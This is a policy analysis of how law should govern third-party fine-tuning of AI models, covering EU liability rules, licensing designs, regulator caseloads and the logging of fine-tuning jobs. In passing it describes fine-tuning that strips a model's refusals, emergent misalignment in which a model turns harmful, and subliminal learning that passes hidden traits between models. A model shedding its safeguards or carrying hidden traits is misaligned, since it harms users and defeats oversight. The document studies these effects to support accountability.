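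The Code's safety chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only systemic-risk models, and its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to it. Signatories must keep assessing a model's risks after release, and they agree that the assessment should include, where reasonably foreseeable, software that others may build around the model. They also recognise the importance of cooperating with "downstream modifiers", which can mean agreeing to share safety information. The Code requires their safeguards to be robust against deliberate attacks such as fine-tuning. A signatory that tested only the unmodified version of an open-weight model would therefore struggle to show that it had followed the Code.

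These commitments don't require the original developer to check each customer's model. Orrick adds that it is unclear who must update the model's documentation after a fine-tune too small to make the fine-tuner a new provider. A business that buys a fine-tuned model might therefore receive documentation that describes only the original.

### Product liability in the EU

Under product liability law, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it was not careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly extends this rule to software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that Recital 13 counts the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

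Someone who modifies another company's product becomes its manufacturer if three conditions hold:

1. The modification is substantial.
2. It took place outside the original manufacturer's control.
3. The modifier then supplies the product, or puts it into service, in the course of business.

Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product-safety law. Where that law sets no test, a substantial modification must change the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee. It must also create a new hazard, change an existing one or increase the risk. The definition has no compute threshold, so fine-tuning on a few thousand examples could qualify.

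Hacker and Holweg propose that courts use the AI Act's dividing line here, but the result would depend heavily on which version courts chose. Almost no fine-tuner would become a manufacturer by this route under the European Commission's one-third criterion. Hacker and Holweg's own test adds consequence scanning, so a company that fine-tuned on biased or risky data would count as a manufacturer however little compute it used.

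The second condition could protect customers of fine-tuning services. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. A company that fine-tunes its own model for a customer on its own machines has arguably done all three. It would then remain liable even if it proved that the defect appeared only after the original release. An open-weight licence that lets anyone modify the model might also count as consent, although that would make the developer answerable for changes it never sees. Courts have yet to settle the point. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

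A fine-tuner can also be a manufacturer just by selling a product under its own name. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A user injured by following a fine-tuned health app's dangerous dose recommendation can therefore claim. If the bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a transfer is safe and she loses €20,000, she has to rely on her contract or on national law.

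A modifier has a defence if the defect concerns a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This works well for physical goods. A garage that fits new brakes, for example, is not liable for a crack in the chassis. The defence is much harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because training on a narrow task can change unrelated behaviour. Training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its answers about money and human extinction. A fine-tuner could hardly show that some part of the model was unaffected without comparing the fine-tuned model with the original.

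Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific knowledge while the product was in the manufacturer's control. A fine-tuner might have relied on this defence for emergent misalignment in 2024, but the argument has become much weaker since the research appeared in 2025.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect, the link or both are likely, and the court must then presume them. The company can try to rebut the presumption, so a fine-tuner would be in a stronger position if it had kept its data and test results.

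### Negligence, and who pays in the end

National law covers much of what the directive leaves out, including defamation and discrimination. In most negligence claims, the victim must show that someone failed to take reasonable care. Hacker and Holweg argue that each party should do what is feasible and reasonable given its control over the model. They cite a 2013 ruling in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions. Google had to act once someone told it about a harmful suggestion, but it did not have to approve each one in advance. By the same reasoning, a fine-tuner would have to act once it learned that its chatbot was accusing a real person of a crime.

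To divide responsibility, Hacker and Holweg would put the same questions to the original and the fine-tuned model. Suppose an expert asks each of them 1,000 questions and counts the harmful answers:

| Original model | Fine-tuned model | Who would be liable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | Fine-tuner |
| 40 | 41 | Original developer |
| 20 | 60 | Possibly both |

If the original developer and the fine-tuner are both liable, the victim can usually claim full damages from either, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other.

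The comparison shows where the behaviour came from, but a court might still blame the other party for failing to prevent it. In the study-assistant case, the original model refuses harmful requests and the fine-tuned one complies, so the comparison points to the fine-tuner alone. Yet the original developer may have known that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. Hacker and Holweg accept that a model's provider can be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alterations or to warn about them. A clear warning, with instructions for retesting, would probably help the developer a great deal in court.

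The test also requires a copy of the original model, which may no longer exist by the time of a lawsuit. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary store where developers could deposit original versions. Under their proposal, a new legal presumption would apply against any developer that had not deposited its model, though the developer could rebut it with other evidence.

Contracts can change how the original developer and the fine-tuner split the loss, but under the EU directive they can't reduce what the injured person receives. Williams and colleagues note that terms of service may include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses, in favour of either side. Suppose a court orders a fine-tuner to pay €300,000, and the original developer is equally responsible. The fine-tuner could normally try to recover €150,000. If its contract capped the developer's liability at a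 year's fees of €4,000, it might recover only that amount and bear the other €296,000, provided national law upheld the cap. Thinking Machines' standard terms contain a cap of this kind, and a small fine-tuner that doesn't read such terms could take on this risk unknowingly.

The directive similarly lets small software companies protect themselves by contract. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can agree not to seek repayment from that company. A small firm supplying a fine-tuned model to a carmaker would have good reason to ask for such a clause.

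### Should fine-tuning have its own liability rule?

Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that it should. On Zhang's account, liability law wrongly treats fine-tuning as an ordinary way of using a model, when it is really "capability reconfiguration", a change to how the model behaves, what risks it carries and which uses it suits. Because the fine-tuner controls that change, Zhang would attach liability to it through five elements:

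- Responsibility depends on who was able to control the risk.
- The fine-tuner's duty of care lasts through the whole life of the fine-tune and adapts as circumstances change.
- Separate liability rules apply to the data.
- If the fine-tune expands the model's capabilities, the fine-tuner answers for what was objectively foreseeable, whatever it personally expected.
- The fine-tuner must disclose risks and keep records.

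Zhang wants these rules to address four problems. A fine-tuner's biases can add to those already in the model. New capabilities can spill over into other areas. Someone may use the model in a setting it does not suit. Responsibility may be split among so many parties that nobody is clearly accountable for any harm.

This proposal would make the most difference in legal systems that still treat a fine-tuner as a mere user. Zhang recognises that the EU has already moved some way from that position, since someone who makes substantial modifications can become a manufacturer. Zhang finds that China's rules on generative AI provide a basis for holding fine-tuners liable but no specific way to assign that liability.

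The foreseeability element is the hardest to apply. Even machine-learning researchers usually missed the side effects that Ye and colleagues designed their datasets to produce, so a court could reasonably decide that an ordinary fine-tuner would not have foreseen them. Fine-tuners would then escape liability for the least visible harms. A judge who relied on hindsight could make the opposite mistake and hold fine-tuners liable for effects that nobody had predicted.

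Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that ordinary liability law in the United States already applies to software unless a statute overrides it. A model bill for state legislatures from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would add specific rules for frontier models and assess each model by what it can do, "whether through initial design or subsequent fine-tuning". A fine-tune that added dangerous abilities could therefore bring a model under the bill. A model built and deployed for one well-defined task in a constrained setting would be exempt.

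The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Hacker and Holweg regret the withdrawal because the directive was meant to help victims prove negligence where several companies had shaped one model. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed the Socialist member Brando Benifei about the gap in liability rules, including how hard it is to assign responsibility when many companies contribute to a system.

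### What economics suggests about splitting the duties

Economists often recommend putting liability on the "least cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses this principle to argue against making AI providers liable when their customers break securities law. For fine-tuning, the principle would make different parties responsible for different precautions.

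An original developer could calculate a repair for the loss of refusals, like Han and Takahashi's add-on, once and give it to everyone. If producing and testing it would cost the developer €200,000, while 1,000 fine-tuners would each spend €5,000 on a repair of their own, or €5 million in total, the developer should do it. But a hospital that fine-tunes a model to write discharge summaries should check whether they leave out allergies, since it has the patient records and the doctors.

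Sharing the loss can also leave both parties too careless. For example, a €6,000 test that cuts the chance of a €2 million accident from 1% to 0.5% is worth running, because it prevents €10,000 of expected loss. But if the fine-tuner pays for the test and would bear only half the loss, the test saves it only €5,000, so it has a financial reason to skip the test. If the fine-tuner's total assets are €100,000, it can lose no more than that, and the test saves it only €500. Liability alone is therefore a weak incentive for small fine-tuners whose models could do great damage. A direct duty to run the test would avoid this problem if someone enforced it.

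Formal models of this market have so far covered other policies. In *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025) modelled an original developer that sells fine-tuning to two competing businesses, which sell products to the public. Measures to increase price competition between the two businesses helped consumers only when computing or data preparation was relatively expensive. Computing subsidies helped only when those costs were relatively low. Measures to increase competition on quality always helped consumers, but they raised the developer's profits and reduced those of the businesses that fine-tuned.

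The economic model does not include accidents or safety duties, so it cannot show how to divide liability. It does show that when competition pushes prices down, each business earns less from improving its AI model and so invests less in fine-tuning, which lowers quality. A safety charge on every training example could similarly discourage fine-tuners from adding good data, whereas a fixed fee for each AI model would not make an extra example more expensive.

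## Should fine-tuning require a licence?

Requiring a licence for every fine-tune would probably be unworkable. One large country could receive tens of thousands of applications a year, and today's tests would miss many of the harmful models. A licence required only for the most capable models, or for hazardous subjects such as pathogens, would be much easier to run, but a government would first have to define which models and data it covered.

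### Three designs

A personal licence would authorise someone to fine-tune models. An agency would check the applicant's identity, purpose and security, and could withdraw the licence after a breach. Currently, a customer whom Microsoft suspends can try another service, and licensing would close that gap. Williams and colleagues suggest that original developers could refuse customers who have broken the rules before, but note that this would require a central register. A list of licence holders could serve as that register. However, the agency would not examine individual models, so a licensed hospital could still accidentally make its model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

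Model approval would instead apply to each fine-tuned model, after it has been trained and can be tested but before it is released. The fine-tuner would submit test results for the original and fine-tuned models, and an agency or an accredited assessor would decide whether the difference was acceptable.

Under a narrow permit scheme, most people could fine-tune without permission, and only those working with the most capable models or on a hazardous subject would need a permit. Williams and colleagues mention data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but warn that it may be impossible to separate such data from general biology. A laboratory's papers on how viruses escape immunity could help someone design a vaccine or a more dangerous virus.

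| Design | Who would decide | Main evidence | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal licence | National AI agency | Identity, purpose, security, past breaches | Days or weeks, once every few years |
| Model approval | Agency or accredited assessor | Tests comparing the original and fine-tuned models | Weeks or months for each model |
| Narrow permit | Agency with security-cleared experts | The original model's abilities, the data, the precautions around the work | A month or more for each project |

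The times are estimates, because no government runs any of these systems for fine-tuning. The US government's voluntary reviews of frontier models last up to 30 days. OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, according to chief executive Sam Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023).

### Licensing proposals for frontier models

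The main licensing proposals of 2023 concerned the companies that build frontier models. That May, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to take the licence away, as Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* records. He wanted to exempt small companies, researchers and open-source projects.

Whether this would have applied to fine-tuners depends on the threshold. Altman thought a compute threshold would be the easiest to write but preferred one based on what a model can do. If the law counted only the compute the hospital used for its own training, the hospital would use far too little to need a licence. Under a capability threshold, its fine-tuned copy of a licensed model would have nearly all the abilities of the original, so the hospital would also need a licence unless the law exempted modified copies.

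At the same hearing, the AI researcher Gary Marcus favoured a process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator. A developer would have to make a safety case explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outsiders would review it. His example was AutoGPT, a modification by third parties, who built software around OpenAI's models but did not fine-tune them.

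In July 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues set out a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation*. A developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly to develop one. They considered licensing justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggested possible large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate.

In that scheme, the original developer would manage the risk of fine-tuning by customers, and the customers would not need a licence. The developer might repeat a light version of its risk assessment every three months to account for new ways of enhancing the model. If the model had some severely dangerous uses, the developer might also restrict fine-tuning. Anderljung and colleagues came closest to licensing fine-tuning when they suggested that further experiments on models too dangerous to deploy could require a regulator's approval.

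Carpenter and Ezell examined approval regulation for frontier AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Williams and colleagues list that paper among works suggesting that modified models may need additional measures. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues for seriously considering approval for frontier models, after substantial groundwork.

Williams and colleagues, including Anderljung, applied the idea more directly to fine-tuners. They wrote that if original models needed approval before release, major modifications might need it again. Their main proposal is milder. It would require the fine-tuners it covers to register, but not to wait for official permission.

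### Positions in 2025 and 2026

Altman no longer supports mandatory approval. Fortune (2025) described his May 2025 Senate testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance. In June 2026, he urged Congress to reject mandatory approval before release and instead fund more testing by the Commerce Department, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit models for voluntary testing before full release. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", but argues that it creates much of the structure a mandatory system would need. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the testing relies on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A fine-tuner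 without access to that benchmark could not use it to check whether its changes had affected a model's hacking ability.

Within weeks, according to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026), the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with separate approval for each customer. This is close to a personal licence, although it covered access to the model in general, not fine-tuning specifically. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the policy writer Dean Ball argued that the voluntary programme had become compulsory licensing in practice, and that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to qualify. SmarterX reports that Ball would instead have government-certified auditors check each company against its own published safety framework.

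Others disagreed about whether the order went too far or not far enough. The International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) welcomed the rejection of mandatory licensing but warned that voluntary reviews could still become gatekeeping that favours established companies. The head of the Future of Life Institute, in *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026), called the order a step in the right direction but said voluntary frameworks "are not enough".

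Proposals from late 2026 differ on who should have to prove what:

- *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have the government sort models into hazard levels, as it does with nuclear facilities, and have independent examiners check the safeguards for each level.
- Anthropic's draft bill would leave release lawful unless a judge found an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).
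- Microsoft asked Congress on 8 December to let the government halt or delay dangerous frontier releases. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges*, reports that the plan would exempt open-weight and smaller models, but require know-your-customer checks from cloud companies that sell frontier-scale computing.

These proposals target frontier models, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the hospital would need a licence. Support for licensing the largest developers is therefore weak evidence of support for licensing fine-tuners.

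### Why check before release?

The best argument for a licence is that some harm cannot be undone. A fine or a lawsuit comes too late if a model has already helped someone release a pathogen. Anderljung and colleagues make this point about frontier models and compare licensing with the permissions governments require for air travel, power generation and drug manufacturing.

Withdrawing a model may also achieve little once others can copy it. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA model on answers from an OpenAI model. They later took the result, Alpaca, offline because of concerns about cost and safety, but the code and instructions for recreating it remained public. Someone who fine-tuned a model for making weapons could lose control of it in the same way.

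Opponents can reply that this argument for licensing is weakest for fine-tuning services, where a licence would be easiest to enforce. A service can switch off a customer's model, which limits the damage, though it cannot take back help the model has already given. When people fine-tune downloaded weights, nobody can switch off the resulting model, but a regulator would also struggle to discover the unlicensed training.

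Vetting people has limits too. Meta at first gave LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for access. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. Supporters of a licence could answer that most security rules are sometimes broken but still stop some people. That argument is fair for a narrow permit, where preventing a single attack could justify the burden. It is weaker for the bank's customer-service model, which could not do comparable damage.

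### A regulator's caseload

The number of applications depends heavily on the design. The estimate below is for one large country and makes these assumptions:

- Hugging Face went from 900,000 models to about 3.2 million in 20 months, so it gains roughly 1.4 million a year.
- A third of the new models are fine-tunes, and a fifth of those fall under the country's law. That makes about 92,000 a year.
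- Worldwide, 100,000 people and organisations fine-tune models. A fifth of them need the country's personal licence, which they renew every three years.
- One fine-tune in 1,000 needs a narrow permit.
- A personal licence takes half a day of an assessor's time and a model approval takes two days. A narrow permit takes 80 days, because four people spend 20 working days on it.
- An assessor works 220 days a year.

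The staff needed are then

assessors = applications per year × days per application / 220.

| Design | Applications a year | Days for each | Assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal licence | 6,700 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Model approval | 92,000 | 2 | 840 |
| Narrow permit | 92 | 80 | 33 |

All the inputs except the published model totals are guesses. The starting total may have been out of date, which would make growth look faster than it was. The estimate also leaves out all models that firms fine-tune privately, and including them could raise the caseload a great deal.

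Two days is also very little time for a review. If each model took 20 days, the agency would need about 8,400 assessors. Even at two days each, a team of 36, the size of the EU unit that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, would need 23 years to review one year's applications. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA had approved over 800 AI medical devices by May 2024, so approving AI products is possible in principle. On these assumptions, though, a fine-tuning regulator would receive 800 applications in just over three days.

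Most models on Hugging Face get very few downloads, but the agency could not reduce its work by setting those models aside, because it would review applications before anyone had downloaded the models. It would have to sort applications by the original model, the data or the intended use.

The narrow permit is manageable only if officials define hazardous data narrowly. Under a definition so loose that one fine-tune in 100 needed a permit, the agency would need about 335 assessors instead of 33.

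### Delay, cost and weak tests

A licence review can take longer than the training itself. One OpenAI customer's model was ready for safety tests 47 minutes after the job began, and a 30-day review would take about 900 times as long. A hospital that retrained its model every month would receive approval for each version just as the next one was due. Each version would need its own approval because two training runs on the same data can produce models with different levels of safety.

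The cost of a licence would burden small fine-tuners most. If an assessor charges $1,000 a day, a two-day review would cost $2,000, more than three times the cost of training Alpaca. Williams and colleagues warn that small companies might leave the market, or ignore the law if they thought enforcement unlikely. Larger companies could spread the cost over more customers, and the market would become more concentrated.

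Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller organisations. Fully subsidising 92,000 reviews a year at $2,000 each would cost taxpayers $184 million annually. Subsidies also would not prevent regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The team's remedies for capture include independent experts and a waiting period before former officials can work for companies they regulated.

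Requiring a licence to train could badly hamper research. Ye and colleagues assembled 6,575 datasets to study side effects, and they would have needed thousands of approvals under a rule that covered every training run. A rule that required approval only before release would mostly avoid this problem. For riskier experiments, Anderljung and colleagues point to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate for testing and must operate under restrictions. A laboratory could similarly hold one permit for a series of fine-tunes, provided the models stay on its own secure machines.

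The problem of poor tests is harder to avoid. Suppose 92 of the 92,000 applications were harmful, and the agency's tests did as well as Egler and colleagues' automated auditor at a 1% false-alarm rate. The agency would approve 40 harmful models and reject about 920 harmless ones. Users might also trust those 40 models more because the agency had approved them.

More staff would help only if they were qualified. Williams and colleagues expect that if many more organisations had to produce safety cases, regulators might examine each one less thoroughly and there might be too few experts. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks who sets the criteria for tests of frontier companies' internal models and who decides that a model is safe enough. These more basic questions would also arise for fine-tuned models.

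Supporters of licensing largely accept that the tests must come first. Anderljung and colleagues called for investment in standards and evaluation methods before strict enforcement, and *Certified Safe* lists preparatory work that governments should do before introducing approval. This is a reason to develop tests now and to wait until they are much better before requiring approval of fine-tuned models.

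### Comparisons with other industries

#### Aircraft modifications

Someone who modifies a certified aircraft in the US or EU needs a supplemental type certificate. Williams and colleagues explain that the applicant need not be the manufacturer. A company that designs new wingtips, for example, must show how they affect the safety of the whole aircraft. A similar requirement would suit fine-tuning well, because training a model on one task can change its behaviour on others.

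Aviation regulators also separate minor changes from major ones, but that distinction does not yet work for fine-tuning. A minor change to an aircraft has no appreciable effect on properties such as weight, balance and structural strength, which engineers can usually calculate in advance. Nobody can yet calculate how a dataset will change a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on 6,000 coding examples looks like a minor change, but it can make a model recommend violence. Language models also have no original certificate to supplement, because governments do not certify them as they certify aircraft.

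#### Generic and altered medicines

Williams and colleagues suggest that developers who fine-tune a model could have to show that it meets the same safety benchmarks as the original, much as the maker of a generic medicine must show that the medicine is equivalent to the original. In the US, for example, a generic must have the same active ingredient, dosage form and strength.

The comparison works only for safety, because a fine-tuner wants the model to behave differently in other ways. The hospital's model should write better discharge summaries than the original and refuse dangerous requests just as often. Even if the two models performed equally well on a list of safety tests, they could still differ in behaviour that the list left out.

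In the EU and UK, companies can make minor changes to their own approved medicines by notifying the regulator, but need advance approval for major changes that could affect safety, quality or efficacy. Notification would suit most fine-tunes, since it involves no wait. As with aircraft, the difficulty is telling minor changes from major ones. Unlike a medicine, a fine-tuned model may also come from an anonymous account rather than an identifiable company.

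#### Advance plans for AI medical devices

The maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan to the FDA. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they might create. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

A company that sells fine-tuning could use a similar plan. The regulator would approve the company's tests, pass marks and list of excluded subjects once, and the company would apply them to every job. The hospital could then get its model the same day, and the regulator would inspect a handful of services instead of 92,000 models.

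However, a device maker controls the changes to its device and knows the device's medical purpose, while a fine-tuning company's customers choose their own data and uses. The company would therefore have to test every finished model, including on subjects far from the customer's task. The plan also could not cover people who train downloaded weights on their own machines.

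## Should fine-tuning jobs be logged, and who should hold the records?

Companies that sell fine-tuning should probably have to log each job. They are well placed to hold most of the records because they see the customer, the original model, the data and the result. A log would mainly help investigators after something had gone wrong, when they need to know which model gave a bad answer, what changed it and who else is using it. It would seldom prevent a harmful fine-tune. The training data is the most sensitive part, but the company may not need to keep a copy if it keeps a fingerprint of the data and the customer keeps the file.

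### What to record

Williams and colleagues sketch a registration duty that would require fine-tuners to tell the authorities which model they modified, what they changed and what they intend to do with the result. A regulator could use this information to decide whom to contact, but an investigator would need more to explain a failure.

| Field | What an investigator could find out |
|---|---|
| Customer | Whom to question, and what else they have trained |
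| Original model and exact version | Whether the fault existed before the fine-tune |
| Copy of the data | Which examples might have taught the behaviour |
| Fingerprint of the data | Whether a file that someone produces later is the one used in training |
| Method and settings | How to repeat the training, and whether a high learning rate might explain lost safeguards |
| Compute | Whether the job was near a legal threshold, and whether the listed data accounts for all the training |
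| Test questions, answers and scores | What the fine-tuner knew before release |
| Finished weights or adapter | Whether the model really gives the reported answer |
| Places and dates of deployment | Who has used the model, and whom to warn |

The version matters because companies update a model without changing its name. Williams and colleagues recommend that original developers number their versions clearly so that others can trace them. If the starting model was itself fine-tuned from another, the record should name each model in the chain.

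The compute field can expose a false entry. If the service measured ten times the compute needed for one pass over the hospital's data, the hospital either made about ten passes or trained on data it had not listed.

The usual fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can recover the file from the hash. Saving the same examples in another format also changes the hash, so it is safer to hash each example separately as well. A common method produces 32 bytes per hash, so the hashes for the hospital's 20,000 examples would take up 640 kilobytes.

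### A medical assistant that gives harmful advice

Suppose a chain of clinics uses a fine-tuning service to build an assistant that answers patients' questions about medicines. They train the first version in March on 12,000 replies written by nurses. In June they train a second version from the same original model, adding 3,000 answers that another AI model drafted. In September, a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks about a sore knee. The assistant recommends ibuprofen, which can cause serious bleeding in people on warfarin.

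With full records, an investigator could proceed as follows:

1. The deployment log shows that the June version answered the patient.
2. She puts the same 1,000 questions to the original model, the March version and the June version. They give 3, 4 and 61 harmful answers, so the problem probably began with the June training.
3. She searches the 3,000 new examples and finds 200 that recommend painkillers without asking what else the patient takes.
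4. The service repeats the June training several times without those 200 examples. Harmful answers fall to about five per 1,000, which is good evidence that the examples caused the problem. A single repeat would be weaker evidence, because results vary by chance.
5. The deployment log lists two other organisations that use the June version, and she warns them.

Suppose the service kept only a hash of the whole June file and a hash of each example. If the clinics still have the file, the investigator can confirm that it is the right one and search it as before. If they have deleted it, she cannot recover the examples. She can still look for the same hashes in other customers' jobs, which would help if the clinics had bought the 3,000 answers from a company that sold them widely. But without the March version or the exact original model, she may not be able to tell when the fault appeared.

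If nobody kept records, she has only the patient's complaint and perhaps a screenshot. She can test the assistant if it is still running, but if the clinics have replaced it, she cannot reproduce the answer, and the clinics and the original developer can blame each other.

### Why a record of the data may not be enough

In the clinics' case, the bad examples are visible once someone looks for them, but that will not always be true. In experiments on subliminal learning, one model passed traits to another through lists of numbers, and someone reading an exact copy of those lists would not have seen any sign of the traits.

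Sometimes a fine-tuned model fails because of what its training data leaves out. Hacker and Holweg imagine a chatbot that gives harmful or suicidal advice because its fine-tuning did not include critical psychological warning signs. Every example in the file could be accurate and kind, so an investigator would probably notice the omission only after seeing how the chatbot failed.

The same data can also affect different models differently, as insecure code did. An investigator who has the data but the wrong original model could repeat the training and mistakenly conclude that it was harmless.

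For these reasons, the finished model is at least as useful a record as the data. Keeping it can take little storage. A LoRA adapter for a model of the hospital's size might take up a few tens of megabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for a full copy of the weights at two bytes per parameter. However, an adapter is useless without the exact model it was trained on, which is one reason for Hacker and Holweg's proposed store of original models.

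### Who should keep the log?

| Keeper | What it can record well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner | Purpose, source of the data, deployment, complaints | Could lose, alter or delete evidence against itself |
| Fine-tuning service | Customer, original model, data, settings, compute, finished model | May not know what happens after a customer downloads the weights |
| Cloud company renting out computers | Customer, payment, chips and hours used | Usually does not know what the customer is training |
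| Public register | Links between models from different companies | Depends on what people submit, and cannot safely publish sensitive data |

The fine-tuner is the only one of the four that always knows what the model is for. Hacker and Holweg advise organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems and an audit trail, partly so they can defend themselves in court. Small businesses could use templates. Hacker and Holweg also suggest that the law should exempt minor modifications from pre-release testing if the fine-tuner documents them and considers their consequences. Zhang would make record retention and risk disclosure compulsory for third-party fine-tuning.

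However, a fine-tuner that holds the only copy of the records can destroy it. A second copy held by the fine-tuning service would help because the service has less reason to protect the customer, although it may want to protect itself if its own checks failed. Today's services would be poor archives, since Amazon's deletes the training data when the job ends and Microsoft's log of its safety test contains only a pass or a fail.

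A cloud company that only rents out machines would struggle to identify most fine-tuning. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, eight of them could finish the hospital's job in about seven and a half minutes, and the bill would look much like one for any other short task. Cloud records are more useful for identifying very large training runs, which occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

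Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary public register for organisations that modify general-purpose models. It would list the core features of each modified model and complement their store of original models. The EU's existing database under Article 71 of the AI Act covers only high-risk systems and holds only descriptive information about them. Hacker and Holweg hope the register would encourage fine-tuners to learn from each other and share safety information. But a voluntary register would mostly attract conscientious companies, and would not include someone who had stripped a model's safeguards to sell it to fraudsters.

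Williams and colleagues would require only the riskiest fine-tuners to register. They also see simple registration and documentation duties as a way for regulators to learn who modifies models before deciding whether stricter rules are necessary. These two aims are in tension, because regulators would learn little about other fine-tuners from such a narrow register.

In a sensible division of records for hosted jobs, the service would keep the finished model, the settings and the hashes, and the customer would keep the data and a deployment log. If the customer later swapped in a cleaner dataset, its hash would not match the service's record. A public register would need only a short entry for each released model, naming its parent model and the organisation to contact.

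#### What public model sites already show

Hugging Face already works as a partial register of fine-tuned models. Uploaders can say in a model's description which model it was built from, and enough uploaders do so to show broad patterns, such as the family trees in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*.

This information is less reliable for a single investigation. Uploaders supply it themselves, so they can leave it out or name the wrong parent model. An entry may also omit which version of the model the fine-tuner downloaded. Even Hugging Face's own counts of Qwen derivatives, given earlier, vary widely depending on which labels it includes.

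An investigator who has both models can often check a claim that one was fine-tuned from the other by comparing their weights, because a short fine-tune usually changes most of the weights very little. A register could run that comparison automatically for public models.

### The US proposal for cloud companies

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report some of those customers' AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign hackers are hard to trace because they rent American servers and quickly move to new ones. The department also worried that these hackers could use rented computers to train models that assist with cyberattacks.

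The US Department of Commerce proposed a rule on customer records for cloud companies, which AGORA's database of AI laws and policies reproduces as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a company would have had to collect and verify the customer's name, address, payment source, email address and telephone number. It would also have had to log the IP address, date and time of each access, and keep all these records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. The rule exempted customers who turned out to be American, so it would not have covered American fine-tuners.

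The second duty concerned large AI models with abilities that could help in a cyberattack. A cloud company would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run once it knew that the run could produce such a model. The report would have covered:

- the customer's identity
- the estimated number of operations
- the start and end dates
- the type of AI chip
- the customer's security practices, including any theft of model weights in the previous four years.

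The form had no fields for the original model, the training data, safety test results or deployment. It could have helped the government find a large training run, but the investigator in the clinics' case would have learned little from it.

The proposal defined training as any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power", which includes fine-tuning. It is less clear whether it would have covered a small fine-tune of a very capable model, because the department left the technical conditions to later rules. If those rules had been based only on the finished model's abilities, a German clinic that spent ten minutes fine-tuning a powerful open-weight model on an American server might have triggered a report.

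Industry groups objected. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effect on users who value privacy and security. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the aim but predicted that the measures would be ineffective. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) favoured abuse detection and deterrence programmes over identity checks. The proposal would already have let a company with a similar, approved programme skip the identity checks, but not the reports on AI training.

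#### Where it stands now

The department does not appear to have finalised the proposal. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the duty to report training. The order behind the identity checks dates from the end of his first term. In spring 2026, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, said cloud companies still had no binding obligation to verify their customers. It reports that Shenzhen University used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, and that this came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

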